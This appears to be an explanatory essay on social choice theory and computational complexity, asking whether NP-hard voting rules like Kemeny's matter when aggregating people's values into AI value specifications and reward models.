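# Does the computational hardness of voting rules matter when people's values are aggregated for AI systems?

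## What is being aggregated, and what makes a voting rule hard to compute

A value specification states what an AI system should weigh or do. It can be a ranking of values, a list of principles or a set of numerical weights. Developers of large language models write such documents and train their systems to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public example, and Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. When a specification should reflect many people's views, someone has to combine those views into one document. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, offers many rules for this. Some are NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that computes their result quickly for every set of ballots. Several of these become easy to compute when the ballots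 share a simple structure, such as a common left-to-right axis. Whether the hardness matters to someone building a specification therefore depends partly on which rule they want and partly on how people rank values.

### Why combining specifications is a voting problem

Even a specification with a single author contains conflicts. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI lists three aims for its models: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's licence to operate. It acknowledges that these can conflict, and it addresses this with a chain of command that sets which instructions take precedence. An author can settle a conflict between aims by writing down which one gives way. But two people who accept all three aims may disagree about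 which should give way, and then the specification needs a procedure for resolving their disagreement.

Much current practice skips this step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model answers, and developers fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, to those comparisons. The usual fit treats conflicting comparisons as noisy readings of one correct judgment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when annotators really disagree, the fit also merges their judgments into a single collective preference, which settles trade-offs between values without making visible how they were chosen.

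The same problem arises in writing a constitution, because someone has to decide which principles to include and how to resolve conflicts between them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note that the inventors of Constitutional AI described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and made for research purposes. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model the task as a committee election in which the candidates are values, the voters are stakeholders, and the elected committee is the constitution.

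How far to accept this depends on why people disagree. If they share one underlying ranking but report it with errors, a designer would want the best statistical estimate of that ranking. If their values really differ, there is no shared ranking to estimate, and the designer has to choose how to compromise. In practice, votes on values probably reflect both errors and genuine differences.

### Profiles, majorities and cycles

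Each of *n* voters ranks *m* alternatives from best to worst, without ties. An alternative may be a value, a principle or a model response. The collection of all *n* rankings is the profile. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of winners, or a full ranking. Winner determination is the problem of computing the rule's result.

To choose between two alternatives, a voting rule only needs to count how many people prefer each. With more than two, it can repeat the count for every pair, and the results make up the majority relation. An alternative that beats every other by majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect such an alternative whenever one exists.

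Condorcet also saw that there may be no such alternative. Write *abc* for a ranking that puts *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, and take three voters with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. The first and third voters prefer *a* to *b*, the first and second prefer *b* to *c*, and the second and third prefer *c* to *a*. Every alternative therefore loses one contest by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. If *a*, *b* and *c* were principles for an AI system, a majority would prefer a specific alternative to whichever one the designer put first. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call such cycles the primary source of paradoxes in voting. They also cite several studies that suggest cycles are rare in real elections, but people may not rank values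 the way they rank politicians.

Different voting rules break a majority cycle in different places. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, here called *x*, *y* and *z*. Four voters rank them *xyz*, four *xzy*, nine *yzx*, four *zxy* and two *zyx*. Majorities prefer *x* to *y* (12 to 11), *y* to *z* (13 to 10) and *z* to *x* (15 to 8).

- The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. The scores are 25 for *z*, 24 for *y* and 20 for *x*, so *z* wins.
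- Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places. That is *z*, with six, and *x* then beats *y* by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs, in this example, drops the narrowest majority, the one for *x* over *y*. What remains is the ranking *yzx*, so *y* wins.

From the same ballots, each alternative wins under one of the three rules.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking. Arrow asked that such a rule work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two alternatives based only on how voters order those two. Only a dictatorship, which copies one fixed voter's ranking, meets all three demands. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to give up the last demand, which makes a great many rules available. These rules differ in fairness,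 resistance to manipulation, and how much work they take to compute.

### What it means for a rule to be hard

Ties aside, a computer can run the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs quickly even on large votes. Kemeny's rule, which dates from 1959, is harder to compute. It returns a ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings, which is a natural way to define the best compromise. Trying every possible ranking soon becomes impractical, because five alternatives allow 120 rankings, ten allow about 3.6 million and twenty allow about 2.4 quintillion. Better methods exist, but no known method has a running time that stays moderate for every set of votes as the number of alternatives grows.

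Computer scientists make "moderate" precise by asking how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

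In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates the gap between finding a solution and checking one with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check 300 given names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Kemeny's rule involves a similar question, which is whether some ranking has at most *k* disagreements with a given profile. Anyone who has such a ranking can prove it by counting the disagreements.

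Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, though Fortnow firmly believes they are not. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time on all inputs only if P equals NP.

Hardness is a statement about the worst case. Assuming that P and NP differ, it rules out an algorithm that is fast on every profile, but not one that is fast on nearly every profile that people would submit. Hardness also concerns how running time grows with the size of the input, so it has no bearing on a vote of one fixed, small size. A laptop can test all 120 rankings of five principles in an instant. Adding voters makes little difference under Kemeny's rule, which needs only the tally of each pairwise contest, and even a million ballots can be tallied in one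 pass.

Such statements can have little bearing on practice, as an episode from October 2026 shows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains what changed. Results that assumed the hypothesis lost their support, but NP-hardness does not depend on it. The algorithm also does not improve on existing methods for other NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

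Szeider then calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the version of the new algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input that large. Practical programs for such formulas have no comparable guarantee but remain the tools to use, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new approach will never beat them. A theoretical speed-up can thus be useless, and a problem that is hard in theory can be manageable on the cases someone cares about. Whether a voting rule is manageable in practice depends on the ballots.

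### Rankings that share a structure

A profile may be manageable because its rankings share some structure. A class of such profiles is called a restricted domain, and Elkind and colleagues describe the search for domains on which hard problems become easy as a search for "islands of tractability". Economists had already studied many of these domains as a way to get rid of Condorcet cycles.

A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line, called the axis, so that each voter likes alternatives less the further they lie on either side of a favourite. For example, it would be odd for a politician whose ideal income tax rate is 20 per cent to prefer 70 per cent to 40 per cent. A profile is single-peaked on a given axis exactly when each voter's top two alternatives, top three, and so on form an unbroken stretch of the line. Only the two ends of the axis can therefore come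 last in anybody's ranking. In the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, three different alternatives come last, so no axis fits.

Single-crossing profiles order the voters instead. The voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of alternatives, the preference between the two switches at most once along the line. Taxpayers lined up by income, for example, might have such preferences about tax rates. If one of them prefers the higher of two rates, perhaps because it pays for benefits, then everyone poorer does too. The same must hold for every pair of rates, though the switch may come at a different point in the line for each pair.

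In a *d*-Euclidean profile, voters and alternatives are points in *d*-dimensional space, and each voter ranks nearer alternatives higher. With *d* = 2, for example, residents of a town might rank its shops by straight-line distance from home. With *d* = 1, all the homes and shops lie on a single street. Every 1-Euclidean profile is both single-peaked and single-crossing, but some profiles with both properties are not 1-Euclidean, because no positions on a line give distances that match every ranking. Two dimensions allow many more profiles, including the three-voter cycle. With *m* − 1 dimensions, every profile over *m* alternatives is possible, so the condition is restrictive only when *d* is small.

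Both conditions are restrictive. Of the 120 rankings of five alternatives, only 16 are single-peaked on a given axis (for *m* alternatives, the number is 2^(*m*−1)). A single-crossing profile over five alternatives contains at most 11 different rankings, however many people vote. But with an odd number of voters, either condition guarantees that the majority relation has no cycles.

### An example with five principles

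Suppose that a developer wants one policy for risky requests, such as a question about combining medicines that could also help someone do harm. Five principles are on the table, in order of increasing caution:

- *a*: follow the user's choice
- *b*: help, and add a warning
- *c*: help with the safe part and withhold dangerous detail
- *d*: refuse unless the user gives a good reason
- *e*: refuse whenever harm is possible

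Five people rank them.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
| Second | *b* | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| Third | *c* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *c* |
| Fourth | *d* | *d* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| Fifth | *e* | *e* | *e* | *a* | *a* |

The profile is single-peaked on the axis from *a* to *e* because each voter's top principles, however many we count, form an unbroken stretch of the axis. Voters 1 and 5 rank the principles in order from one end to the other. Voter 2 ranks *b* first, then *a*, then the rest from left to right. Voter 3's top principles grow from *c* to *bc*, then *bcd*, then *abcd*. Voter 4's grow from *d* to *cd*, then *cde*, then *bcde*.

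It is also single-crossing, with the voters in the order of the table. Five alternatives make ten pairs, and each pair switches exactly once:

| Between voters | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | *ab* |
| 2 and 3 | *ac*, *ad*, *bc* |
| 3 and 4 | *ae*, *bd*, *be*, *cd* |
| 4 and 5 | *ce*, *de* |

If the principles sit on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the voters at 0, 0.8, 1.8, 2.8 and 4, every ranking in the profile lists the principles from nearest to farthest from the voter. The Condorcet winner is *c*, which beats *a*, *b* and *d* by three votes to two and *e* by four to one.

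Adding one voter can destroy this structure. Suppose a sixth voter thinks half-answers are worse than either extreme, and ranks *a* first, *e* second and the three compromises below them. Because voters 1 and 5 hold exactly opposite rankings, the only possible axis is the one from *a* to *e*, or its mirror image, and the new voter's top two choices are at opposite ends of it. The profile is therefore no longer single-peaked. It is also no longer single-crossing, because the new voter doesn't fit anywhere in the ordering of voters. The new voter's opinion is coherent, and people could hold it on principle.

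Whether computational hardness matters here depends on two questions. Would a sensible designer choose a hard rule at all, when easy ones such as the Borda count are available? If so, would people's rankings be structured enough, or the vote small enough, to compute the result in practice anyway?

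## Setting up the vote, and the rules used now

Whoever sets up a vote chooses the alternatives, the ballot format, and the kind of result the voting rule returns. These choices largely determine whether a computationally hard rule is considered at all.

### What people vote on

People can rank abstract values such as privacy, honesty or autonomy. A list of values is short enough to rank in full, but the winning order gives little guidance on a specific request, and two people may mean different things by the same word. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a person's value system into a set of weights, which record how much each value matters to the person, and a table of scores, which record how well the person thinks each option serves each value. In its example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing.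 One scores car sharing higher on safety because he thinks he drives badly, while another gives the private car the highest possible safety score. These two could vote differently even if they agreed completely on how much safety matters.

Written principles are closer to what developers train on. "Withhold dangerous detail" gives a model more specific guidance than the word "safety" does. But a list of principles can keep growing, since anyone can propose another or reword an old one.

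Model responses are even more concrete. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at putting it into rules, which is a reason to show them finished answers. But votes on the answers to one prompt don't determine how to answer the next, so a person or a fitted model has to generalise from them.

Conitzer and colleagues consider letting the alternatives be all possible parameter settings of a neural network, but reject the idea as conceptually intractable. They take voting on probability distributions over responses more seriously, because language models already pick their answers partly at random.

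### What a ballot looks like

Conitzer and colleagues want a ballot that people find natural to fill in, that reveals something about their values, and that a developer can use for training. An open comment box does well on the first two criteria, but the comments are hard to train on. Asking people to rank neural networks by inspecting their weights would produce usable data, but people would find the task unnatural and their rankings would reveal nothing about their values.

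The common ballot formats differ mainly in how much work they require from each person. Someone can rank five values in a few minutes, but can hardly rank a hundred principles. With approval ballots, people only mark whether they accept each item, and with pairwise comparisons, they choose the better of two items. Numerical ballots also record how strongly people feel. For example, in a grant programme run by OpenAI, the Inclusive.AI team gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements.

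If each person compares two responses only once, an evenly split vote could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps hold strong, opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish these cases, but that two per person can reveal the whole distribution of voter types under mild conditions. With only one comparison per person, it is also impossible to see directly whether any individual's ranking fits a common axis.

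### How large the real exercises are

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how a language model behaves. The project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, collected votes on Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements and add their own. Anthropic (2023) reports that about 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. Participants largely agreed on most statements, though Polis identified two separate opinion groups. Anthropic used the results to produce a constitution of 75 principles.

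These votes are far from a profile of rankings, because they contain almost no information about how individuals would order one principle against another. The average participant voted on about 3 per cent of the statements. If Polis had shown statements at random, only about one person would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Where they disagreed, either another model or a researcher proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It describes no voting rule for any of these steps, and it leaves disagreements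 among the participants to future research.

In the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, a 2020 consultation on energy policy asked residents to assess six policy options and explain their reasons. Researchers inferred from the answers how each resident ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used the results for 876 people.

| Exercise | People (*n*) | Alternatives (*m*) | Data per person |
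|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | about 1,000 | 1,127 statements | 34 votes on average |
| Model Spec survey | about 1,000 | 4 responses per prompt | full rankings for 5 to 20 prompts |
| Energy consultation | 876 | 5 values | one inferred ranking |

The hardness of Kemeny's rule would not have mattered in any of the three cases. With only four responses or five values, a computer can try every ranking. With 1,127 statements, the search would be enormous, but nobody had full rankings to aggregate. Computation becomes a concern for numbers in between, for instance if a developer asked people to rank the 75 principles of the finished constitution by priority.

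### What the vote returns

A single winner is enough for deciding which policy to follow on risky medical requests. A ranking is more useful when principles conflict, because it shows which one takes priority. A constitution of fixed length needs a set of winners. For contested questions, Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that a rule could pick a few responses that together reflect what voters want, and the model could present them as a list. RLHF produces a reward function, which also scores responses that nobody voted on.

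The choice depends on what a developer wants to do with disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims. A model can present the range of views people hold, adopt a stated perspective faithfully on request, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. A set of responses suits the aim of showing a range, several separate specifications suit a model that adapts to the user, and matching a population requires a probability distribution. A single ranking fits none of the three particularly well, although a developer who must pick one default still needs something like it.

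### Reward models rank by Borda score

RLHF does not look like an election, but under idealised conditions it gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Fix one prompt, and write *P*(*y*, *z*) for the share of people who prefer response *y* to response *z*. The Bradley–Terry model, which most developers use to fit rewards, gives each response a reward *r* and predicts that

*P*(*y*, *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

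The model predicts an even split between two responses with equal rewards. If their rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer the response with the higher reward. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable.

The Borda score of *y* is the probability that a random person prefers *y* to a response drawn at random from the pool. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this is the ordinary Borda count on a different scale. The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues present it, assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool, and that each response can receive any reward. Under these assumptions, if the best fit has finite rewards, it gives *y* a higher reward than *z* exactly when *y* has the higher Borda score.

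The proof is short. Imagine raising the reward of *y* by a tiny amount. The fit improves if the model has been predicting too few wins for *y*, and gets worse if it has been predicting too many. At the best fit neither change can help, so the predicted and actual win rates are equal:

Borda(*y*) = the average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

The right-hand side grows with *r*(*y*), and it is the same function of the reward for every response because the average is always over the same pool. So a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. The central identity dates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

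In the earlier example with 23 voters, where majority preferences form a cycle, the Borda count put *z* narrowly ahead of *y*, with *x* last. If the rewards average zero, the Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.12 for *z*, 0.06 for *y* and −0.17 for *x*. It predicts that 51 per cent of people prefer *z* to *y*, although 13 of the 23 prefer *y*. No set of rewards could reproduce the cycle, because rewards rank the responses in a single order. The later training step can magnify a small lead, since optimising hard against the reward shifts much of the model's probability to the top response.

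Many developers first ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every *P*(*y*, *z*) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of pairwise contests that it wins. Ranking by this share is Copeland's rule, so majority labelling changes the voting rule, even if a developer uses it only to remove noise. Among the 23 voters, each alternative wins one contest, so all three tie.

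Copeland's rule, like the Borda count, takes little computation. It checks each pair of alternatives once, which means 499,500 checks for 1,000 alternatives. Fitting a separate reward to each response is a convex optimisation problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall, and standard methods find it efficiently. Real reward models are neural networks trained on sparse data, so they only approximate these rules. Training them takes far more computation because of the networks' size, not because of NP-hardness.

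### Maximal lotteries

Another way to handle a cycle is to choose the winner at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. The margin of *y* over *z* is the number of people who prefer *y* minus the number who prefer *z*. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the alternatives whose expected margin over any single alternative is at least zero. If a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the probability.

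For the 23 voters, the margins are 1 for *x* over *y*, 3 for *y* over *z* and 7 for *z* over *x*. The maximal lottery chooses *x* with probability 3/11, *y* with 7/11 and *z*, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Its expected margin against *x*, for example, is (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0, and its expected margins against *y* and *z* are also zero.

To find the odds, a computer needs *m* probabilities that add up to one and satisfy one inequality for each alternative. These conditions are all linear, so the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed replacement for RLHF, extends the idea to whole language models. It trains a model so that its answers win pairwise comparisons as often as possible against whichever rival model does best against it.

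A maximal lottery does not reproduce the spread of opinion. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent the other, it always gives the majority's answer, whereas a model built to match the population would give the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time. Choosing at random is natural for responses and stranger for principles, but Constitutional AI already draws a principle at random each time the model critiques and revises an answer, and a maximal lottery could set the odds of each draw.

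Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared maximal lotteries with Borda by how well off people are on average. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(β × the difference in utility), so a larger β means more reliable choices. A rule's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, for the worst possible population. When each person makes one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about β/2, and maximal lotteries attain that bound. Borda's distortion is at least about β when β is large. With β = 10, maximal lotteries therefore achieve at least about a fifth of the best possible average utility, while Borda can fall to about a tenth.

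The gap widens when training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it does in practice. The worst case for RLHF then gets exponentially worse as β increases, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds. Results for typical populations may be much better than these worst cases. Still, the lower bound applies to every rule that uses such comparisons, so no NP-hard rule could give a better guarantee of this kind.

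### Merging numerical weights

When people express their values as weights, researchers have mostly merged the weights by minimising distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues use ℓ*p*-regression to find the collective value system that minimises the sum of the *p*-th powers of its differences from the individual ones. The choice of *p* is an ethical one. With *p* = 1, the method is utilitarian and minimises total disagreement. As *p* grows, large differences count for more, until at *p* = ∞ the method is egalitarian and minimises the largest difference.

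Suppose five people give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If privacy is aggregated separately from other values, its collective weight is 0.2 with *p* = 1 (the median), 0.32 with *p* = 2 (the mean) and 0.5 with *p* = ∞ (the midpoint between the extremes). The egalitarian result, *p* = ∞, depends only on the lowest and highest weights, so the person at 0.9 could raise it by exaggerating. The problem is convex for every *p* from 1 upwards, so the computation is easy and the argument is about which *p* to use.

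Because a single compromise may represent nobody, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let people form several agreements. Each participant starts from their own weights and scores and has a limit on how far they will compromise. In every round, a participant's position moves towards those of the people they are linked to, but it is also pulled back towards their original position, most strongly on the values they weight most heavily. Links break when two positions are too far apart for either person's limit, and each connected group that remains settles on a shared value system.

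With the Dutch energy data, the tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one person. Loosening the limits in steps produced eight groups, then three, then one. In the eight-group version, becoming the country's sustainable energy provider ranked first in one group and last in another. The method also split 36 countries in the European Values Study into two groups. The mainly western group leaned towards permissiveness, and the mainly eastern group, which also included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity.

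Participants were closer to their group's agreement than to a single ℓ*p* compromise, but some of that gain is automatic, because smaller groups nearly always fit their members better. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley–Terry model to learn several sets of weights from pairwise comparisons. They make the trade-off explicit by scoring the result on both how well each group's weights represent its members and how distinct the groups are. Both methods need little computation because neither searches every way of dividing people into groups. A developer who needs one default for everybody would still have to merge the groups' value systems.

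### What the cheap rules give up

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose three voters rank *abc* and two rank *bca*. Majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *a* to *c* and *b* to *c*, so the majority preferences form the ranking *abc*. Yet *b* wins the Borda count by seven points to six. Borda therefore violates what *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise majority consistency, the requirement that a rule return the majority ranking whenever one exists. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Every voter places *b* first or second, while two of the five put *a* last, so a developer who wants a specification that few people strongly oppose may prefer *b*. Critics of Borda reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

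Copeland's rule is consistent with majorities but lacks separability, the property that when two groups produce the same ranking, the merged group produces it too. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven alternatives in which a group of five voters and a group of three produce the same collective ranking, with *a* first and *b* second. When the two groups vote together, *b* ranks ahead of *a*. A developer who surveyed two countries and found the same priorities in each could therefore get different priorities from the pooled data, and would have to explain why.

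Kemeny's rule has both properties. If each pairwise choice in a ranking has majority support, no other ranking can have fewer disagreements with the voters. And because disagreements add up across groups, a ranking that is best for each of two groups is also best for the two combined.

| Rule | Returns the majority relation when it is a ranking | Separable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | no | yes | polynomial |
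| Copeland | yes | no | polynomial |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | NP-hard |

All three respect unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the result ranks *a* above *b*. A reward function that has to generalise can violate this minimal requirement. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Because the same weights score every response, only some rankings are possible. They prove that for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the one behind Bradley–Terry, the fitted reward can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every voter prefers.

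The construction has three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a near-copy of each. Most voters rank *a* highest and the rest rank it near the bottom, but all of them place the copy *c*′ just above *c*. Compared with *c*, the copy has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, though the increase is smaller than the decrease. Some weights reproduce the majority's entire ranking, including *c*′ above *c*, but they make the second feature count for much more than the first. Minimizing the loss means fitting the big differences between *a*, *b* and *c* well, which requires other weights. Since *c* and *c*′ are almost identical, ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss, even though the voters agree unanimously on that pair.

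Fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency in this setting, but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each pairwise contest. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the alternative with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights allows in that position. This rule never reverses a unanimous preference, and it runs in polynomial time because it needs only about *m*² small linear programs.

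Ge and colleagues also examine a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which chooses the weights whose ranking has the fewest disagreements with the voters. Its loss function is not convex, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. They note that Kemeny's rule is generally NP-hard and offer only an exponential-time exhaustive search. The linear version satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency, but it also fails unanimity.

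Their counterexample has six voters and 20 alternatives. Together, the voters' preferences order the weights of seven features in a cycle, which any ranking has to break somewhere. Breaking it at the one point where all six voters agree reverses one pair of alternatives and adds six disagreements. Breaking it anywhere else reverses three pairs and adds twelve. The rule minimises disagreements, so it overrides the unanimous preference. If the rule is required to respect unanimous preferences, it is no longer separable.

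In the same work, the number of possible rankings with *d* features is at most about *m* raised to a power proportional to *d*. If a reward depended on only three or four interpretable features, a computer could therefore list all these rankings and pick the best in polynomial time. But the internal representations of language models have thousands of dimensions, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

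### Whether a harder rule is worth it

The argument for Kemeny's rule is strongest when a developer needs one fixed order of priority for a few dozen principles, which rules out a lottery. The developer may reasonably want an order that respects majorities and stays the same when groups with identical results merge. Kemeny's rule meets both conditions, while Borda meets only the second and Copeland only the first.

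Choosing a set of principles gives another reason. Suppose that 60 per cent of participants approve one list of 75 principles and 40 per cent approve a completely different list. A constitution made of the 75 most approved principles would contain nothing from the minority's list. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which is designed to give every voter at least one principle they like, would include something from both lists, but it too is NP-hard in general. Some polynomial-time rules also protect minorities, so the example supports choosing the committee rule carefully more than it supports choosing a hard one.

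However, anyone can recheck a Borda count, while checking a Kemeny ranking means showing that no other ranking is better. This difference matters if the public is to trust the result. Precision may also be worth little. OpenAI reports that many teams in its grant programme saw public opinion change often, even from one day to the next. In the Model Spec survey, most of the discretion lay in selecting the prompts, interpreting the disagreements and reviewing the proposals, and an exact optimum for the rankings would not have changed any of that.

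A developer can partly test whether a rule that is harder to compute is worth the extra computation. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the voters at random into two halves, applying each candidate rule to both, and choosing the rule whose two rankings disagree on the fewest pairs. Finding the most consistent rule is computationally hard, but the paper's version, which samples random splits, is efficient in practice. If Kemeny's rule were no more consistent than Borda on a given set of ballots, the developer would have one less reason to do the extra computation. However, the test measures only consistency, so a rule that overrode the same minority in both halves would pass.

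## Rules that are hard to compute for unrestricted rankings

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that some respected voting rules are NP-hard to compute, including Kemeny's rule and one that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876. In the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) count this work among the few precursors of computational social choice, which became a field only in the early 2000s. Researchers have since proved that many other rules are hard to compute, including several that a designer of value specifications might want.

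### Rules for a ranking or a single winner

The Kemeny, Slater, Dodgson and Young rules all put a Condorcet winner first when there is one, but they handle cycles differently. In the earlier example with 23 voters, majorities prefer *x* to *y* (12 to 11), *y* to *z* (13 to 10) and *z* to *x* (15 to 8).

Kemeny's rule returns the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, which here is *yzx*, with 30 disagreements. It gives a designer a full order of priority and accounts for the size of each majority. Slater's rule returns a ranking that reverses as few majorities as possible, regardless of their size. It could suit a designer who trusts the direction of each majority but not its size, though it produces more ties. Here *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* each reverse one majority, so all three tie.

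Dodgson's rule counts how many swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots would turn an alternative into a Condorcet winner, and elects the one that needs the fewest. If one voter with the ranking *xyz* switched to *yxz*, *y* would beat both rivals, so *y* needs one swap. *z* needs two and *x* needs four. Young's rule, from 1977, removes voters instead of changing their ballots. To become a Condorcet winner, *y* needs two voters removed, *z* needs four and *x* needs eight.

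Both rules suit the choice of a single default policy, and a designer could publish the scores along with the winner. A Dodgson score of one means that the policy would beat every rival by a majority if one voter swapped two adjacent options in their ranking. A defect of Dodgson's rule is that duplicating every ballot can change the winner.

### Rules for a set of principles

The Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses a set of *k* alternatives. It scores each possible set by adding up the positions of the voters' favourite members of that set on their ballots, and the set with the smallest total wins. With approval ballots, it chooses the set that gives the most voters at least one alternative they approve. Monroe's rule adds the condition that every chosen alternative represents the same number of voters. Under proportional approval voting, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in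 1895, a voter who approves *r* of the chosen alternatives adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*r* to the set's score, and the set with the highest total wins.

Suppose twelve people choose a constitution of four principles. Eight approve one long list, three approve a second and one approves a third, and the lists don't overlap. Choosing the four most approved principles takes all four from the first list. Chamberlin–Courant takes at least one principle from each list, and the fourth can come from any of them. Monroe's rule and proportional approval voting both take three from the first list and one from the second.

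Chamberlin–Courant therefore suits a short menu of responses in which each user should find something acceptable. The other two rules are easier to defend for a constitution, because its principles all govern the same model and it seems odd to give one person in twelve as much space as eight could get.

Chamberlin–Courant is hard to compute even when each person approves only two principles. If each principle is drawn as a dot and each person as a line joining the two principles they approve, then *k* principles can satisfy everybody exactly when *k* dots can touch every line. Deciding whether *k* dots can do this is the vertex cover problem, which Richard Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems, meaning problems that are both NP-hard and in NP.

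The proof applies only when *k*, the number of options chosen, can grow. A computer can find the best three responses out of 50 by trying all 19,600 possible sets, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten principles out of 100.

### How hard each rule is

Deciding whether some ranking has at most 30 disagreements is in NP, because anyone given such a ranking can quickly count its disagreements. A designer is more likely to ask whether a best ranking puts *y* first. A ranking with *y* first isn't enough to prove this, because one must also show that no other ranking has fewer disagreements.

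Questions of this kind often belong to a class called Θ₂ᵖ ("theta-two-p"). A computer could answer any question in this class in polynomial time if it could send all its queries to a solver for NP problems at once. For Kemeny's rule, it would ask, for every number *t*, whether some ranking has at most *t* disagreements and whether some ranking with *y* first has at most *t*. If the smallest *t* with a "yes" answer is the same for both questions, *y* is a winner. A problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ if it belongs to Θ₂ᵖ and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, which includes all of NP.

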